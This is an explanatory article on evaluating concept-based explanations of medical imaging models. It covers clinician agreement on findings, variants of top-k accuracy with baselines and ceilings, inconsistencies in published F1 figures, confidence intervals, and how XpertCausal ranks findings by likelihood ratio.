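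Some of the low overlap comes from disagreement about the diagnosis. The model and the clinician agreed on the diagnosis for 871 of the 1,089 images, and the published averages imply an overlap of about 0.33 on these and close to zero on the rest. This is to be expected because the list is divided into criteria for melanoma and criteria for nevi, and people who disagree about the diagnosis will mostly choose from different halves. Such disagreement must also have lowered the overlap between pairs of clinicians, who often misdiagnosed these lesions when working unaided. Separating the pairs who agreed on the diagnosis from those who did not would better show how much clinicians disagree about what is visible.

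But even an overlap of 0.33 is low. If two competent clinicians would write such different lists, a model's top-k accuracy against one clinician's list depends heavily on which clinician the researchers asked.

### Agreement on chest X-rays, skin lesions and breast scans

The clinicians in the melanoma study chose which criteria to mention. Agreement is often better when readers have to say whether each finding is present, but it varies widely between findings. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had radiologists assess 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis* compares two radiologists on 60 chest X-rays, and *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic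 BIRADS Lexicon* covers the terms for breast masses on ultrasound.

| Images | Agreement between individual readers |
|---|---|
| 1,100 chest X-rays (alpha) | Nodule 0.18, fluid in the lungs 0.23, pneumothorax 0.37, airspace opacity 0.44, enlarged heart 0.51, fracture 0.51 |
| 60 chest X-rays (kappa) | Consolidation 0.31, swollen hilar lymph nodes 0.38, opacity 0.48, pleural effusion 0.52, enlarged heart 0.74, cavity 0.79, fibrosis 0.82 |
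| Breast ultrasound (kappa) | Margin 0.33, echo pattern 0.41, shape 0.45, features behind the mass 0.54, boundary 0.56, orientation 0.66 |

The figures for the 60 X-rays are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for consolidation, for example, runs from 0.08 to 0.54. Still, radiologists often disagree about some of the most important findings, including nodules, which can be an early sign of lung cancer, and the margins of breast masses, which account for a third of the labels in Harmanani and colleagues' ultrasound dataset.

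There is less evidence for dermoscopy. *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022) notes that few studies of agreement have been published and that most used fewer than 50 cases per observer. In *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas*, dermatologists labelled the same images as a colleague with more than 20 years of experience. For an atypical pigment network, four had a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 for agreement with that colleague, and two scored lower. For atypical globules, kappa ranged from the 0.21–0.40 band to the 0.61–0.80 band, so the same label can be fairly reliable from one dermatologist and unreliable from another.

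Papers that report only percentage agreement can make labels seem more reliable than they are. *Dermoscopy of skin metastases in advanced cancer* reports agreement above 90% for most features, but two readers can easily reach 90% on a rare feature by both answering "absent" nearly every time. In *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*, readers agreed about lung cavities on 82% of X-rays, but kappa was only 0.31. Verbal descriptions of kappa don't help much either, because 0.31 is "fair" on the scale in *Dermoscopic‐Pathologic Correlates of Invasiveness and Nevus Visibility in Nevus‐Associated Melanoma* and "poor" on the one in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*.

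Training readers to a common standard does not remove the disagreement. *Standardized Interpretation of Chest Radiographs in Cases of Pediatric Pneumonia* describes 14 readers who had to pass a test before they could assess children's X-rays. Only half passed at the first attempt. The main reading panel then agreed on the presence or absence of any consolidation in 78% of images (kappa 0.50), and a separate panel of arbitrators agreed in 84% (kappa 0.61).

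### Improving the labels

Using several annotators can make labels more reliable, but the rule for combining their answers matters. Duggan and colleagues gave each X-ray to two separate panels of three radiologists and measured how well the panels agreed under different rules. Majority voting raised agreement on airspace opacity from 0.44 to 0.62 and on an enlarged heart from 0.51 to 0.66. For fractures, agreement was higher when a finding counted as present if any of the three radiologists saw it (0.75) than under majority voting (0.64). Radiologists overlook subtle fractures but usually accept them once a colleague points them out. The same rule did not improve agreement on opacities (0.43), where the radiologists could all see the white area but disagreed about what it was.

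Chanda and colleagues followed this any-reader rule when they merged annotations by union. It suits features that annotators are likely to overlook, but it is a poor choice for matters of judgement, such as whether a nevus simulates a melanoma. *Comparative Dermoscopic Analysis of Melanoma In Situ Versus Thin Invasive Melanoma* counted a feature only if both dermatologists had marked it. The choice of rule can greatly change a model's score. In the Dice example, the two clinicians named four different criteria in total, and only grey patterns appeared on both lists. A model that ranks grey patterns first has a top-1 accuracy of 25% if the truth is the union of the lists and 100% if it is the overlap.

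Annotators can also discuss their disagreements. In Duggan and colleagues' study, the radiologists on a panel exchanged anonymous comments online, and two rounds settled 88% of disputes. In one case, a radiologist outvoted on whether a heart was enlarged measured its width against the chest's and convinced the others. Discussion raised agreement between the two panels on fluid in the lungs from 0.30 under majority voting to 0.44, but agreement on nodules stayed low, at 0.33. The panels also reached opposite conclusions about one possible pneumothorax after discussing it.

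Labels can record any doubt that remains. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) used lung nodules that several radiologists had scored for features such as spiculation. They counted spiculation as present if the median score was 3 or more, which treats a borderline nodule the same as an obvious one. They also excluded nodules with a median malignancy score of exactly 3, although clinicians might particularly want help with these cases. Rafferty and Rajan recommend keeping the uncertainty. A top-k score can do this by weighting each finding by the share of annotators who recorded it. If three radiologists record a mass and one of them also records an irregular hilum, the weights are 1 and 1/3, and a model that lists only the mass scores 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%.

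For developers who have only reports, Jain and colleagues trained VisualCheXbert to predict from the text what radiologists would see in the image. Its labels agreed better with those of radiologists who read the images than did the labels of a radiologist who read the same reports, by between 0.12 and 0.21 in average F1. But VisualCheXbert learned from the output of an image model, so a developer who used its labels as the truth would partly be testing one model against another.

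A model's score is easier to interpret next to a human one, whatever labels are used. Researchers can ask a second clinician to list the k most important findings for each test image and score that list with the same formula. If the clinician gets 60%, a model with 58% is doing about as well as can be shown with these labels, but the same 58% would be poor if the clinician got 90%. Chanda and colleagues helpfully reported the overlap between clinicians, which is needed to judge the model's 0.27. Rafferty and colleagues' 2026 paper gives no human figure for its top-k scores.

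A model may beat the second clinician because it has learned the first clinician's habits from thousands of training labels, rather than because it detects more in the images. The second clinician had no chance to learn those habits. To rule out this explanation, researchers need test labels from clinicians who did not label any of the training images.

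## Calculating top-k accuracy and judging the number

"Top-k accuracy" has several variants, so two researchers can report different scores from the same ranked lists and recorded findings. To interpret a score, a reader also needs to know what a list made without using the image would score, and what a perfect list would score.

### Three images scored in several ways

Suppose a test set has three chest X-rays, and a model ranks two findings for each.

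| X-ray | Recorded findings | Model's ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mass | Nodule, Mass |
| B | Mass, Irregular Hilum | Mass, Nodule |
| C | Unremarkable | Unremarkable, Nodule |

With k = 1, the model scores 0 on A because its first finding is wrong. It scores 1/2 on B and 1 on C, for an average of 50%. With k = 2, it scores 1, 1/2 and 1, for an average of 83%. The standard formula averages over images in this way.

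Researchers can instead pool the findings. The test set has four recorded findings, and the two-item lists include three of them, so the pooled score is 75%. Pooling gives B twice the weight of any other X-ray because B has two findings, while averaging by image gives every X-ray the same weight.

A more lenient variant counts an X-ray as a success if the list includes at least one recorded finding. The model then scores 67% at k = 1 and 100% at k = 2, although it never found the irregular hilum.

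Precision at k is the share of listed findings that are in the record. At k = 2 it is 50%, because every list has one right name and one wrong name, which is always "Nodule". A wrong name lowers top-k accuracy only when it takes the place of a recorded finding, as "Nodule" does on A at k = 1 and on B at k = 2.

*ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter measure, the share of images whose explanation contains no wrong findings. Its explanations can also state that a finding is absent, and a wrong "absent" counts as an error. On the three X-rays, this score falls from 67% at k = 1 to 0% at k = 2, because every two-item list wrongly includes "Nodule".

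| Variant | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded findings captured, averaged by image | 50% | 83% |
| Recorded findings captured, pooled | 50% | 75% |
| Images with at least one recorded finding captured | 67% | 100% |
| Images with every recorded finding captured | 33% | 67% |
| Precision | 67% | 50% |
| Images with no wrong finding listed | 67% | 0% |

Some researchers avoid choosing k by using the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 when the right answer comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) uses it in simulations to measure how highly an explanation ranks a concept known to be correct. If we count only the first correct finding on each X-ray, the model here scores 1/2, 1 and 1. The average is 83%, which also doesn't reflect the missed hilum.

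Definitions can change even within one group's work. In 2024, Rafferty and colleagues defined the score as the proportion of recorded findings captured. In 2025, they counted a prediction as successful if "the ground truth concept" was one of the two highest-scoring concepts, which makes sense only if each X-ray has one recorded finding or if one hit is enough. In their 2026 paper, they returned to the mean proportion.

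### What a list scores without the image

The lowest useful baseline is a list of k findings drawn at random. If a model can name M findings, each has a k/M chance of being on that list, so the list includes k/M of an image's recorded findings on average, however many there are. For the 28 findings in the 2024 study, this gives 3.6% at k = 1, 17.9% at k = 5 and 35.7% at k = 10. The model scored 27.3%, 74.9% and 88.1%, about 7.6, 4.2 and 2.5 times as high.

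Chance accuracy is higher for the lenient variant. If an image has two recorded findings, five names picked at random from 28 have a 33% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 23/28 × 22/27).

A model can easily beat a random list because some findings are much more common than others. The prevalence baseline lists the k most common findings for every image. On the three X-rays, "Mass" is the most common, and listing it every time scores 1, 1/2 and 0, or 50% on average. Adding "Unremarkable" raises the average to 83%. The model also scored 50% at k = 1 and 83% at k = 2, but at k = 2 the baseline describes every X-ray as both showing a mass and unremarkable, which would be useless to a clinician.

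"Unremarkable" and "Irregular Hilum" each occur once in this example, but "Unremarkable" is the better choice for the fixed list because it is the only finding on its X-ray. In general, the contribution of a finding f to the score of a fixed list is

$$w_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,f\in G_i}\frac{1}{|G_i|}$$

where N is the number of images and G_i is the set of recorded findings in image i. Here w is 50% for "Mass", 33% for "Unremarkable" and 17% for "Irregular Hilum". These contributions always add up to 100% over all findings, and the strongest fixed list consists of the k findings with the largest contributions. Developers should choose that list on the training images and score it on the test images, as they would with a model.

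Rafferty and colleagues (2024) did not report a prevalence baseline, but their data are enough for a rough estimate. Half of their X-rays were healthy, so with six groups, always answering "Unremarkable" would score about 50% at k = 1, three times the 16.7% expected from a random list. The model scored 97.1%, far above both. Even if it was right about every healthy X-ray, it must have averaged at least 94% on the cancerous ones.

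The 28-finding model beats this baseline by much less than it beats chance. Four of its findings indicate a healthy scan, and together they contribute about 50% if healthy reports contain no cancer findings. A fixed list of those four plus the most common cancer finding would therefore score at least 52% at k = 5, since the largest of the 24 cancer contributions is at least their average. At k = 10, the fixed list would score at least 62.5%. The model scores 74.9% at k = 5 and 88.1% at k = 10.

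At k = 1, a fixed answer might have beaten the 28-finding model. Always giving the most common of the four healthy phrases would score at least 12.5%, and about 50% if every healthy report used only that phrase. The model's 27.3% lies between these figures, so whether it beat a fixed answer depends on how radiologists worded the healthy reports.

A stricter baseline uses an ordinary classifier to predict "cancer" or "healthy", then a lookup table to list the findings that most often accompany that diagnosis. In the three-image example, if the classifier diagnosed every X-ray correctly, this baseline would output "Mass", "Mass" and "Unremarkable" and score 83% at k = 1, compared with the model's 50%. A model that scores no higher than this baseline may give clinicians little information about the individual patient beyond the diagnosis.

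### The highest possible score

A list of k names can match at most k findings, so the highest possible score on an image is min(k, |G|)/|G|. Averaging this over the test set gives the ceiling. For the three X-rays, the ceiling at k = 1 is (1 + 1/2 + 1)/3, or 83%, because one name can't match both findings on B. At k = 2 it is 100%.

The ceiling makes the 97.1% in the 2024 study somewhat surprising. At k = 1, an X-ray with two recorded groups can score at most 50%, and one with three or more can score even less. If q is the share of X-rays with two or more groups, the average can't exceed 1 − q/2, so a true average of 97.1% means q is at most about 6%. Since healthy X-rays should have only "Unremarkable", at most about 12% of the cancerous ones can have two or more groups.

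That seems low, though it is possible. Radiologists often describe a mass with enlarged lymph nodes. Reports on patients with cancer also commonly include phrases like "heart size is normal", which a simple search could record as "Normal". The 2024 grouping put "hilar mass" under Irregular Hilum alone, but a search for "mass" would also match that phrase. In 2026, Rafferty and colleagues extracted two findings from "hilar mass".

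One explanation would be that the researchers counted an X-ray as correct if its top group matched any recorded group. The maximum score would then be 100%, however many groups an X-ray had. The reported percentages don't settle whether they did this. The test set had 238 X-rays, and 97.1% corresponds to 231 of them. The 28-finding model's 27.3% corresponds to 65 X-rays, but its 74.9% and 88.1% don't correspond to whole numbers. If those scores came from the test set, they must include partial credit, as the paper's definition implies. The six-group score could be the share of X-rays counted as correct, or an average that includes partial credit and happens to fall close to a whole number of X-rays.

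The paper is also somewhat unclear about which X-rays the score covers. Rafferty and colleagues describe the 238-image test set, but when they compare their model with CXR-LLaVA, they report the 97.1% for all 2,374 X-rays. These include the training images, on which a model usually does better than on new ones.

Developers can report a score's position between the baseline and the ceiling:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

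Kappa makes the same correction for agreement between readers. The model in the three-image example scores 0 at both values of k because it does no better than the best fixed list. In the 2024 study, the six-group model scores about 94% at k = 1 if the ceiling is 100%. The 28-finding model scores at most 48% at k = 5, with a prevalence baseline of at least 52%.

### Checking the 2025 comparison

In 2025, Rafferty and colleagues compared three systems on 3,590 chest X-rays. XpertXAI chooses from 17 findings supplied by a radiologist. XCBs is a concept bottleneck model that learns its own concepts from radiology reports, and CXR-LLaVA writes a report. The researchers compared each system's output with the findings they had extracted from the original reports. The figures in the table below are theirs, except those in the last column.

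| System | Output | Precision | Recall | Published F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | Two findings | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.823 |
| XCBs | Five concepts | 0.588 | 0.854 | 0.799 | 0.696 |
| CXR-LLaVA | Written report | 0.713 | 0.418 | 0.658 | 0.527 |

F1 is normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the last two columns should match, but averaging over several findings can make them differ. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that researchers use two formulas, both called macro F1. The first averages the F1 scores of the individual classes, while the second takes the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall. In one of the paper's examples, the same predictions score 0.02 with the first formula and 0.50 with the second.

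But this ambiguity cannot explain the 2025 table. Opitz and Burst prove that the average of the separate F1 scores is never higher than the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall. If the table's precision and recall are averages over findings, its F1 scores could be lower than the values in the last column but not higher, yet all three are higher.

The F1 scores are also higher than the ordinary means of precision and recall, which are 0.827, 0.721 and 0.566. F1 can't exceed that mean for a single finding or image, or for averages if all three columns weight the findings or images in the same way. So unless some of the numbers are misprints, the columns can't all use the same averaging method. Perhaps precision and recall give every finding equal weight, while F1 gives more weight to common findings.

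The paper's table of diagnostic performance has the same problem. It gives the ordinary image classifier, InceptionV3, a precision of 0.555, a recall of 0.731 and an F1 of 0.740, which is higher than either.

Using the harmonic means keeps the three systems in the same order and increases XpertXAI's lead over XCBs from 0.043 to 0.127, so the inconsistency does not seem to have favored the researchers' own model. Comparing the published 0.842 with an F1 from another paper still requires knowing how each was calculated.

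The precision figures are also hard to interpret because the systems gave lists of different lengths. For an X-ray with one recorded finding, precision can't exceed 50% with a two-item list or 20% with a five-item list. If XpertXAI always listed two findings and its published precision of 0.772 is an average over X-rays, at least 54% of the X-rays would need to have two or more recorded findings.

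If precision and recall are pooled, we can also calculate the average number of recorded findings per X-ray from them. With k names per X-ray, precision is hits divided by k times the number of X-rays, and recall is hits divided by the number of recorded findings. The average is therefore k × precision / recall. This gives 1.75 for XpertXAI and 3.44 for XCBs, although both used the same X-rays and reports. Either the figures are not pooled, or the researchers let several of XCBs' concepts match the same recorded finding.

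The recall figures are more informative. XpertXAI captured more of the recorded findings with two concepts than XCBs did with five (0.854). Recall can't fall as a list gets longer, so XCBs would have scored no higher with two. A random list of two of the 17 findings would average 11.8% recall, so XpertXAI was clearly using the images or favoring common findings. The paper has no prevalence baseline to show how much each contributed.

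XpertXAI also had an advantage because it was trained to predict the same findings that the researchers used for scoring, while XCBs discovered its own concepts and CXR-LLaVA generated free text. A report that described a mass with a phrase missing from the radiologist's list would get no credit for it. CXR-LLaVA had the advantage of training data that included MIMIC-CXR, the source of the test images, but it still had the lowest recall.

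Rafferty and colleagues also report that ClinicXAI, their earlier model for lung cancer alone, had a concept accuracy of 100%. They describe XpertXAI's performance as slightly lower and suggest that this is because its list of findings is longer. But they are comparing an accuracy with an F1 score on a different dataset, so the size of the drop is unknown. If the 100% is a top-1 score with partial credit, then no test image had more than one recorded group.

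### Comparing lists of different lengths

Longer lists raise recall but are more likely to contain an error. If each listed finding has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a two-item list has no errors 90% of the time and a five-item list 77% of the time. Short lists therefore tend to do better on the stricter score in *ReCAP*, and an empty list would get 100%.

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues tested how much list length matters. Their method, ReCAP, consults predicted findings one at a time and stops when it is confident enough of the diagnosis. In a simulation, they compared it with a standard rule that always consults the finding expected to be most informative. The simulated model misread each of eight findings 5% of the time. When all the methods had to use the same number of findings, the share of explanations without errors differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between them.

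The difference grew when each method determined when to stop. In a version where the model had to label every finding it consulted as present or absent, ReCAP used 2.00 findings on average and the standard rule used 5.15. ReCAP's explanations were free of errors more often (91.0% compared with 82.3%), but only because they were shorter. Its individual findings were wrong slightly more often than the standard rule's (4.8% compared with 4.2%).

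List length probably explains much of ReCAP's advantage on real images too. Across five medical datasets, an average of 84.7% of its explanations had no errors, compared with 65.4% for the strongest earlier method. ReCAP's explanations averaged 2.02 findings, while the earlier method's averaged 4.71. If errors were independent and every explanation had the average length, these scores would correspond to similar error rates per finding, 7.9% for ReCAP and 8.6% for the earlier method. This calculation is rough because it combines five very different datasets.

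Nahiduzzaman and colleagues also compared the methods using explanations of equal length on microscope images of blood cells. ReCAP's accuracy stayed above 90% with two to ten findings, while the other methods generally became less accurate as their explanations got longer. On this dataset, ReCAP's findings were also more reliable. For models that use every finding to make a diagnosis, the researchers took only the most heavily weighted ones, as many as ReCAP used on average.

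Cutting ranked lists to the same k is simple, but comparing them with a written report is harder because the report has no ranking and may mention two findings for one patient and seven for another. Researchers can count the recognised findings in each report and take the same number from the top of the ranked model's list for that patient. They should publish precision alongside recall, since changing the length of the list can raise either one.

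Even when the lists being compared are the same length, the result can depend on k. The 2026 paper by Rafferty and colleagues plots scores for k = 1 to 5 with 11 findings. A random list would score 9.1% at k = 1 and 45.5% at k = 5. XpertCausal captured the largest share of recorded findings at low k, but the version that learned its own links was slightly ahead at k = 5. Some convergence between the models' scores is inevitable as k increases, because they must all reach 100% at k = 11.

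### Rare findings and separate scores

An average over images can hide complete failure on a rare finding. Suppose 2% of X-rays show an irregular hilum, always together with one other finding. A model that never lists the irregular hilum loses half a point on each of those X-rays, which lowers its overall score by only one percentage point. This model would serve a patient badly if their cancer was visible mainly at the hilum.

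Developers can expose such failures by calculating recall separately for each finding. Recall is the percentage of X-rays recorded as having the finding where the model lists it in its top k. In the three-image example, recall at k = 2 is 100% for "Mass", 100% for "Unremarkable" and 0% for "Irregular Hilum". The average of these three is 67%, compared with 83% when averaging by image. Developers should also publish how often the model wrongly lists each finding, because "Nodule" appears on every list here but has no recall score.

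Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for top-k accuracy. Rafferty and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC for each of the 11 findings in their 2026 model. "Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum", which they describe as one of the rarer findings, has the highest accuracy, at 90.1%, but the second-lowest AUROC, at 0.730. "Infection" has a higher AUROC of 0.770, even though its accuracy is the lowest, at 71.1%.

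This is because accuracy counts every X-ray on which the model correctly reports that a finding is absent. If an irregular hilum or mediastinum appeared on 5% of X-rays, a program that always answered "absent" would be 95% accurate. That program would beat the model's 90.1% for any finding present on fewer than 9.9% of X-rays. Its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance, because it gives every image the same score.

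A finding with a good AUROC can still be left off the top-k list. AUROC compares scores for the same finding across images, while top-k accuracy depends on how different findings rank within the same image. A model that always gives "Irregular Hilum" a score of 0.3 when it is present and 0.1 when it is absent has a perfect AUROC for that finding. But if "Opacities" and "Pleural Disease" always score above 0.4, "Irregular Hilum" will never appear in the top two.

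### How uncertain the score is

A test set is a sample of patients, so a different sample would give a different score. If the 97.1% in the 2024 study means 231 correct X-rays out of 238, its 95% confidence interval runs from 94.1% to 98.6%. The interval for the 28-finding model's 27.3% runs from 22.0% to 33.3%. These intervals are too far apart for chance in the choice of test images to explain the difference between the two models. If the scores include partial credit, the intervals should be slightly narrower, because partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average.

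Many medical datasets are small. One of the datasets in *ReCAP* has only 200 skin images, and several methods score 32.5%, 35.0% or 37.5% on it, matching 13, 14 and 15 error-free explanations out of 40. The 95% interval for 14 out of 40 is 22% to 50%, so a difference of 2.5 points does not show that one method is better. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues repeated their experiments three times with different random starting points, which shows how much the results vary with training but does not add any patients.

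Large test sets can still be too small for rare findings. The 2026 study set aside 10% of its 40,083 X-rays for testing, or about 4,000. A finding present on 1% of them would appear about 40 times. If the model listed it on 20 of those X-rays, its recall for that finding would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 65%.

For scores with partial credit, developers can use the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After doing this a few thousand times, they take the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. They should draw patients instead of individual X-rays, because X-rays of the same patient tend to look alike and produce the same errors. The 2026 dataset has one X-ray per examination, but a patient may have had several examinations.

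To compare two models, developers should score both on each resampled test set and calculate the difference. The models' separate intervals can overlap even when one model is reliably better, because the same difficult X-rays lower both scores. This method would suit the 2026 comparison of XpertXAI and XpertCausal, which share a first stage.

A narrow confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients were sampled. With 3,590 X-rays, the margin for a proportion near 84% is about 1.2 percentage points either way. The published F1 for XpertXAI differs by 1.9 points from the harmonic mean of its own precision and recall, so the choice of F1 formula matters more here than the sampling error.

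## Ranking the findings and deciding how many to show

The top findings can be the ones most likely to be present in the image or the ones that contributed most to the diagnosis. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia in a patient who also has heart disease, and it assigns a 95% probability to an enlarged heart and 70% to consolidation. Ranking by probability puts the enlarged heart first, but ranking by influence puts consolidation first because an enlarged heart is not evidence of pneumonia.

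In the simplest bottleneck models, the second stage multiplies each finding's score by a weight and adds up the results. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) define a concept's influence on a single image as its weight times its score, and warn that the score alone is a misleading measure of importance. A finding with a score of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2 adds only 0.18 to the total, while one with a score of 0.5 and a weight of 2 adds 1.

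Weights can also be negative. *CE-FAM* (2025) ranks concepts by the size of their contribution, whether for or against. Its list for the indigo bunting, a blue bird, includes "yellow", which counted heavily against that answer. A clinician who saw such an entry on a plain list of findings would take it as a reason for the diagnosis, so developers should either mark opposing findings or leave them out, as XpertCausal does.

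### How XpertCausal ranks findings

Rafferty and colleagues trained and tested XpertCausal on 40,083 chest X-rays, with 11 findings and six diagnostic labels. They compared it with XpertXAI and with a version of XpertCausal that learned its own links between diseases and findings. All three use the same first stage, so they start from the same 11 probabilities for each X-ray.

Most bottleneck models go directly from findings to diagnosis. XpertCausal instead starts with how likely each disease is to produce each finding, using a formula called a noisy-OR:

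$$P(c_f = 1 \mid \mathbf{y}) = 1 - (1-\lambda_f)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jf})$$

The left side is the probability that finding f is present in a patient with the set of diseases y. η_jf is the probability that disease j produces the finding by itself, and the "leak" λ_f is the probability that the finding appears for some reason outside the model. The finding is absent only if every cause fails to produce it, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from 1.

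Take "Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum", which the radiologist linked strongly to malignancy and weakly to cardiac failure. With invented values of 0.7 and 0.1 for these links and a leak of 0.05, the formula gives:

| Patient has | Calculation | Probability of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Neither disease | 1 − 0.95 | 5.0% |
| Cardiac failure | 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 | 14.5% |
| Malignancy | 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 | 71.5% |
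| Both | 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 74.4% |

The radiologist's table sets the starting strength of each link, and training then adjusts it. Where the radiologist saw no link, the strength stays at zero.

To make a diagnosis, the model reverses the calculation with Bayes' rule, in which the sum covers every possible combination of diseases z:

$$P(y \mid c) = \frac{P(y)\,P(c \mid y)}{\sum_{z} P(z)\,P(c \mid z)}$$

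If we ignore cardiac failure and assume that 10% of patients have a malignancy, then 7.15% of patients have both a malignancy and an irregular hilum (10% × 71.5%), and 4.5% have an irregular hilum without a malignancy (90% × 5%). A patient with an irregular hilum therefore has a 61% chance of malignancy (7.15/11.65). XpertCausal makes the same calculation with all 11 findings and every combination of the five diseases. There are only 32 combinations, including no disease, so it can calculate the answer exactly.

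The model's prior, P(y), is the frequency of each combination in its training data. Rafferty and colleagues removed some healthy X-rays to balance the dataset, so these frequencies probably overstate how common disease is in an ordinary clinic.

XpertCausal ranks findings by log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely a finding is with the disease than without it. In this example, an irregular hilum is 14.3 times more likely with a malignancy (71.5/5), so its log ratio is 2.66. Opacities have many causes, so their leak might be 0.25 and their link to malignancy 0.1. They would then be only 1.3 times more likely with a malignancy (32.5/25), with a log ratio of 0.26.

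The paper does not specify how to combine the ratio with an uncertain prediction. One natural rule weights the log ratio for "present" by the finding's predicted probability and the log ratio for "absent" by one minus that probability. In the table below, "Mass" has the same link and leak as the irregular hilum.

| Finding | Predicted probability | Log ratio if present | Log ratio if absent | Contribution |
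|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.90 | 2.66 | −1.20 | 2.27 |
| Opacities | 0.80 | 0.26 | −0.11 | 0.19 |
| Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.20 | 1.11 |

The two most probable findings are "Mass" and "Opacities", but the two with the largest contributions are "Mass" and "Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum". XpertXAI and XpertCausal gave these same lists for the hilar mass.

A finding's contribution also depends on the patient's other diagnoses. If the patient has cardiac failure, which can also widen the hilum, an irregular hilum is only about five times more likely with a malignancy than without one (74.4/14.5). An influence ranking can therefore change when the model adds a second diagnosis, even though the image and predicted findings stay the same.

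### What the comparison established

XpertCausal diagnosed better than the other models. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right.

| Model | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
| Version with learned links | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
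| Ordinary network | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |

Rafferty and colleagues also compared link strengths with the radiologist's table. XpertCausal's strengths averaged 0.73 for links the radiologist considered strong and 0.10 for weak ones, compared with 0.58 and 0.31 for the version that learned its own links. They call this "graph faithfulness", but it measures agreement with a radiologist, which is plausibility. Some of the agreement comes from the design, since XpertCausal started from the radiologist's table and could not add links to it.

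XpertCausal scored highest on the top-k test when k was small, but by k = 5 the version with learned links was slightly ahead. The researchers argue that small k matters most because an explanation should be short. They report the scores only in a graph, so readers cannot tell exactly how large XpertCausal's lead was.

This comparison isolates the effect of the ranking rule quite well. XpertXAI doesn't use its decision tree to produce its list, so XpertCausal would have produced the same list if it had ranked by probability.

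It is surprising that ranking by influence scored higher, because if a model's probabilities are accurate, the k most probable findings capture the most recorded findings on average. Top-k accuracy also divides by the number of findings recorded for each image, which can slightly change the best order. XpertCausal's higher score therefore suggests that the first stage's probabilities were not comparable across findings. One likely reason is that the researchers weighted findings differently in training to compensate for rarity, which tends to inflate the probabilities of rare findings.

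Recalibrating each finding on the validation images could test where XpertCausal's advantage comes from. For example, if only half of the hearts that score 0.8 for enlargement are enlarged, 0.8 becomes 0.5. If ranking by the corrected probabilities did as well as XpertCausal's ranking, the advantage would have come from correcting the probabilities, not from ranking by influence.

### Whether recorded findings can test a ranking by influence

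The ground truth records which findings are present, not which ones influenced the model's diagnosis. Suppose a report mentions a mass and an enlarged heart, and the model diagnoses only cancer. A correct influence ranking would place the enlarged heart near the bottom. If its top two findings were "Mass" and "Opacities", it would score 50%. A list with "Mass" and "Enlarged Heart" would score 100%, even though the enlarged heart had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

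The same problem arises when the model makes a mistake. If it diagnoses cancer because it wrongly detected a mass, "Mass" belongs on the influence list but adds nothing to the score, like "chest drain" in the pneumothorax example.

The mismatch probably lowered XpertCausal's score only slightly. Its diagnostic labels came from the same reports as its findings, and a patient with an enlarged heart would often be labeled with cardiac failure too. Most recorded findings were therefore relevant to some diagnosis.

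Ranking by influence can also favour circular findings. XpertCausal can attribute "Infection" only to pneumonia or to the leak, so if the leak is small, "Infection" will have a very high likelihood ratio and top the list for pneumonia.

Presence labels are still useful for checking whether the most influential findings are in the image. Aysel and colleagues propose measuring this as the precision of the concepts ranked most influential. They tested models that attach concepts to an already trained classifier, using photographs of birds, and found that even the most influential concepts were often absent from the image. A clinician would rightly object to such an explanation, even if it accurately described the model.

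Testing the order of the findings is harder. *CE-FAM* notes that no ground truth exists for how much each concept contributed, and relies on inspecting examples to assess the contributions. A stronger test would alter a finding's score and measure how much the diagnosis changes. It is also not yet known whether clinicians find XpertCausal's lists useful, because Rafferty and colleagues have not yet done their planned evaluation with radiologists.

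### How a correct finding slips down the list

A model can rely on the right finding and still rank it low if many other findings have similar scores. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* measures this in a simulation based on pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. The simulation had two classes of artificial slides, and each slide had 20 patches with scores for 989 concepts. One concept was the true difference between the classes. Some of the others were spurious, with scores that also differed between the classes, and the rest were random noise.

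They trained a model to tell the classes apart and checked where the true concept ranked in its explanation. They repeated this 100 times for each setting and calculated the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the true concept always comes first and 0.2 if it always comes fifth.

The true concept had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.3 or lower when its scores separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.75 and there were at least 15 spurious concepts. It therefore ranked first in at most 30% of runs, since each first place counts as 1 in the average. The test was deliberately hard, with the spurious concepts averaging an AUROC of 0.7.

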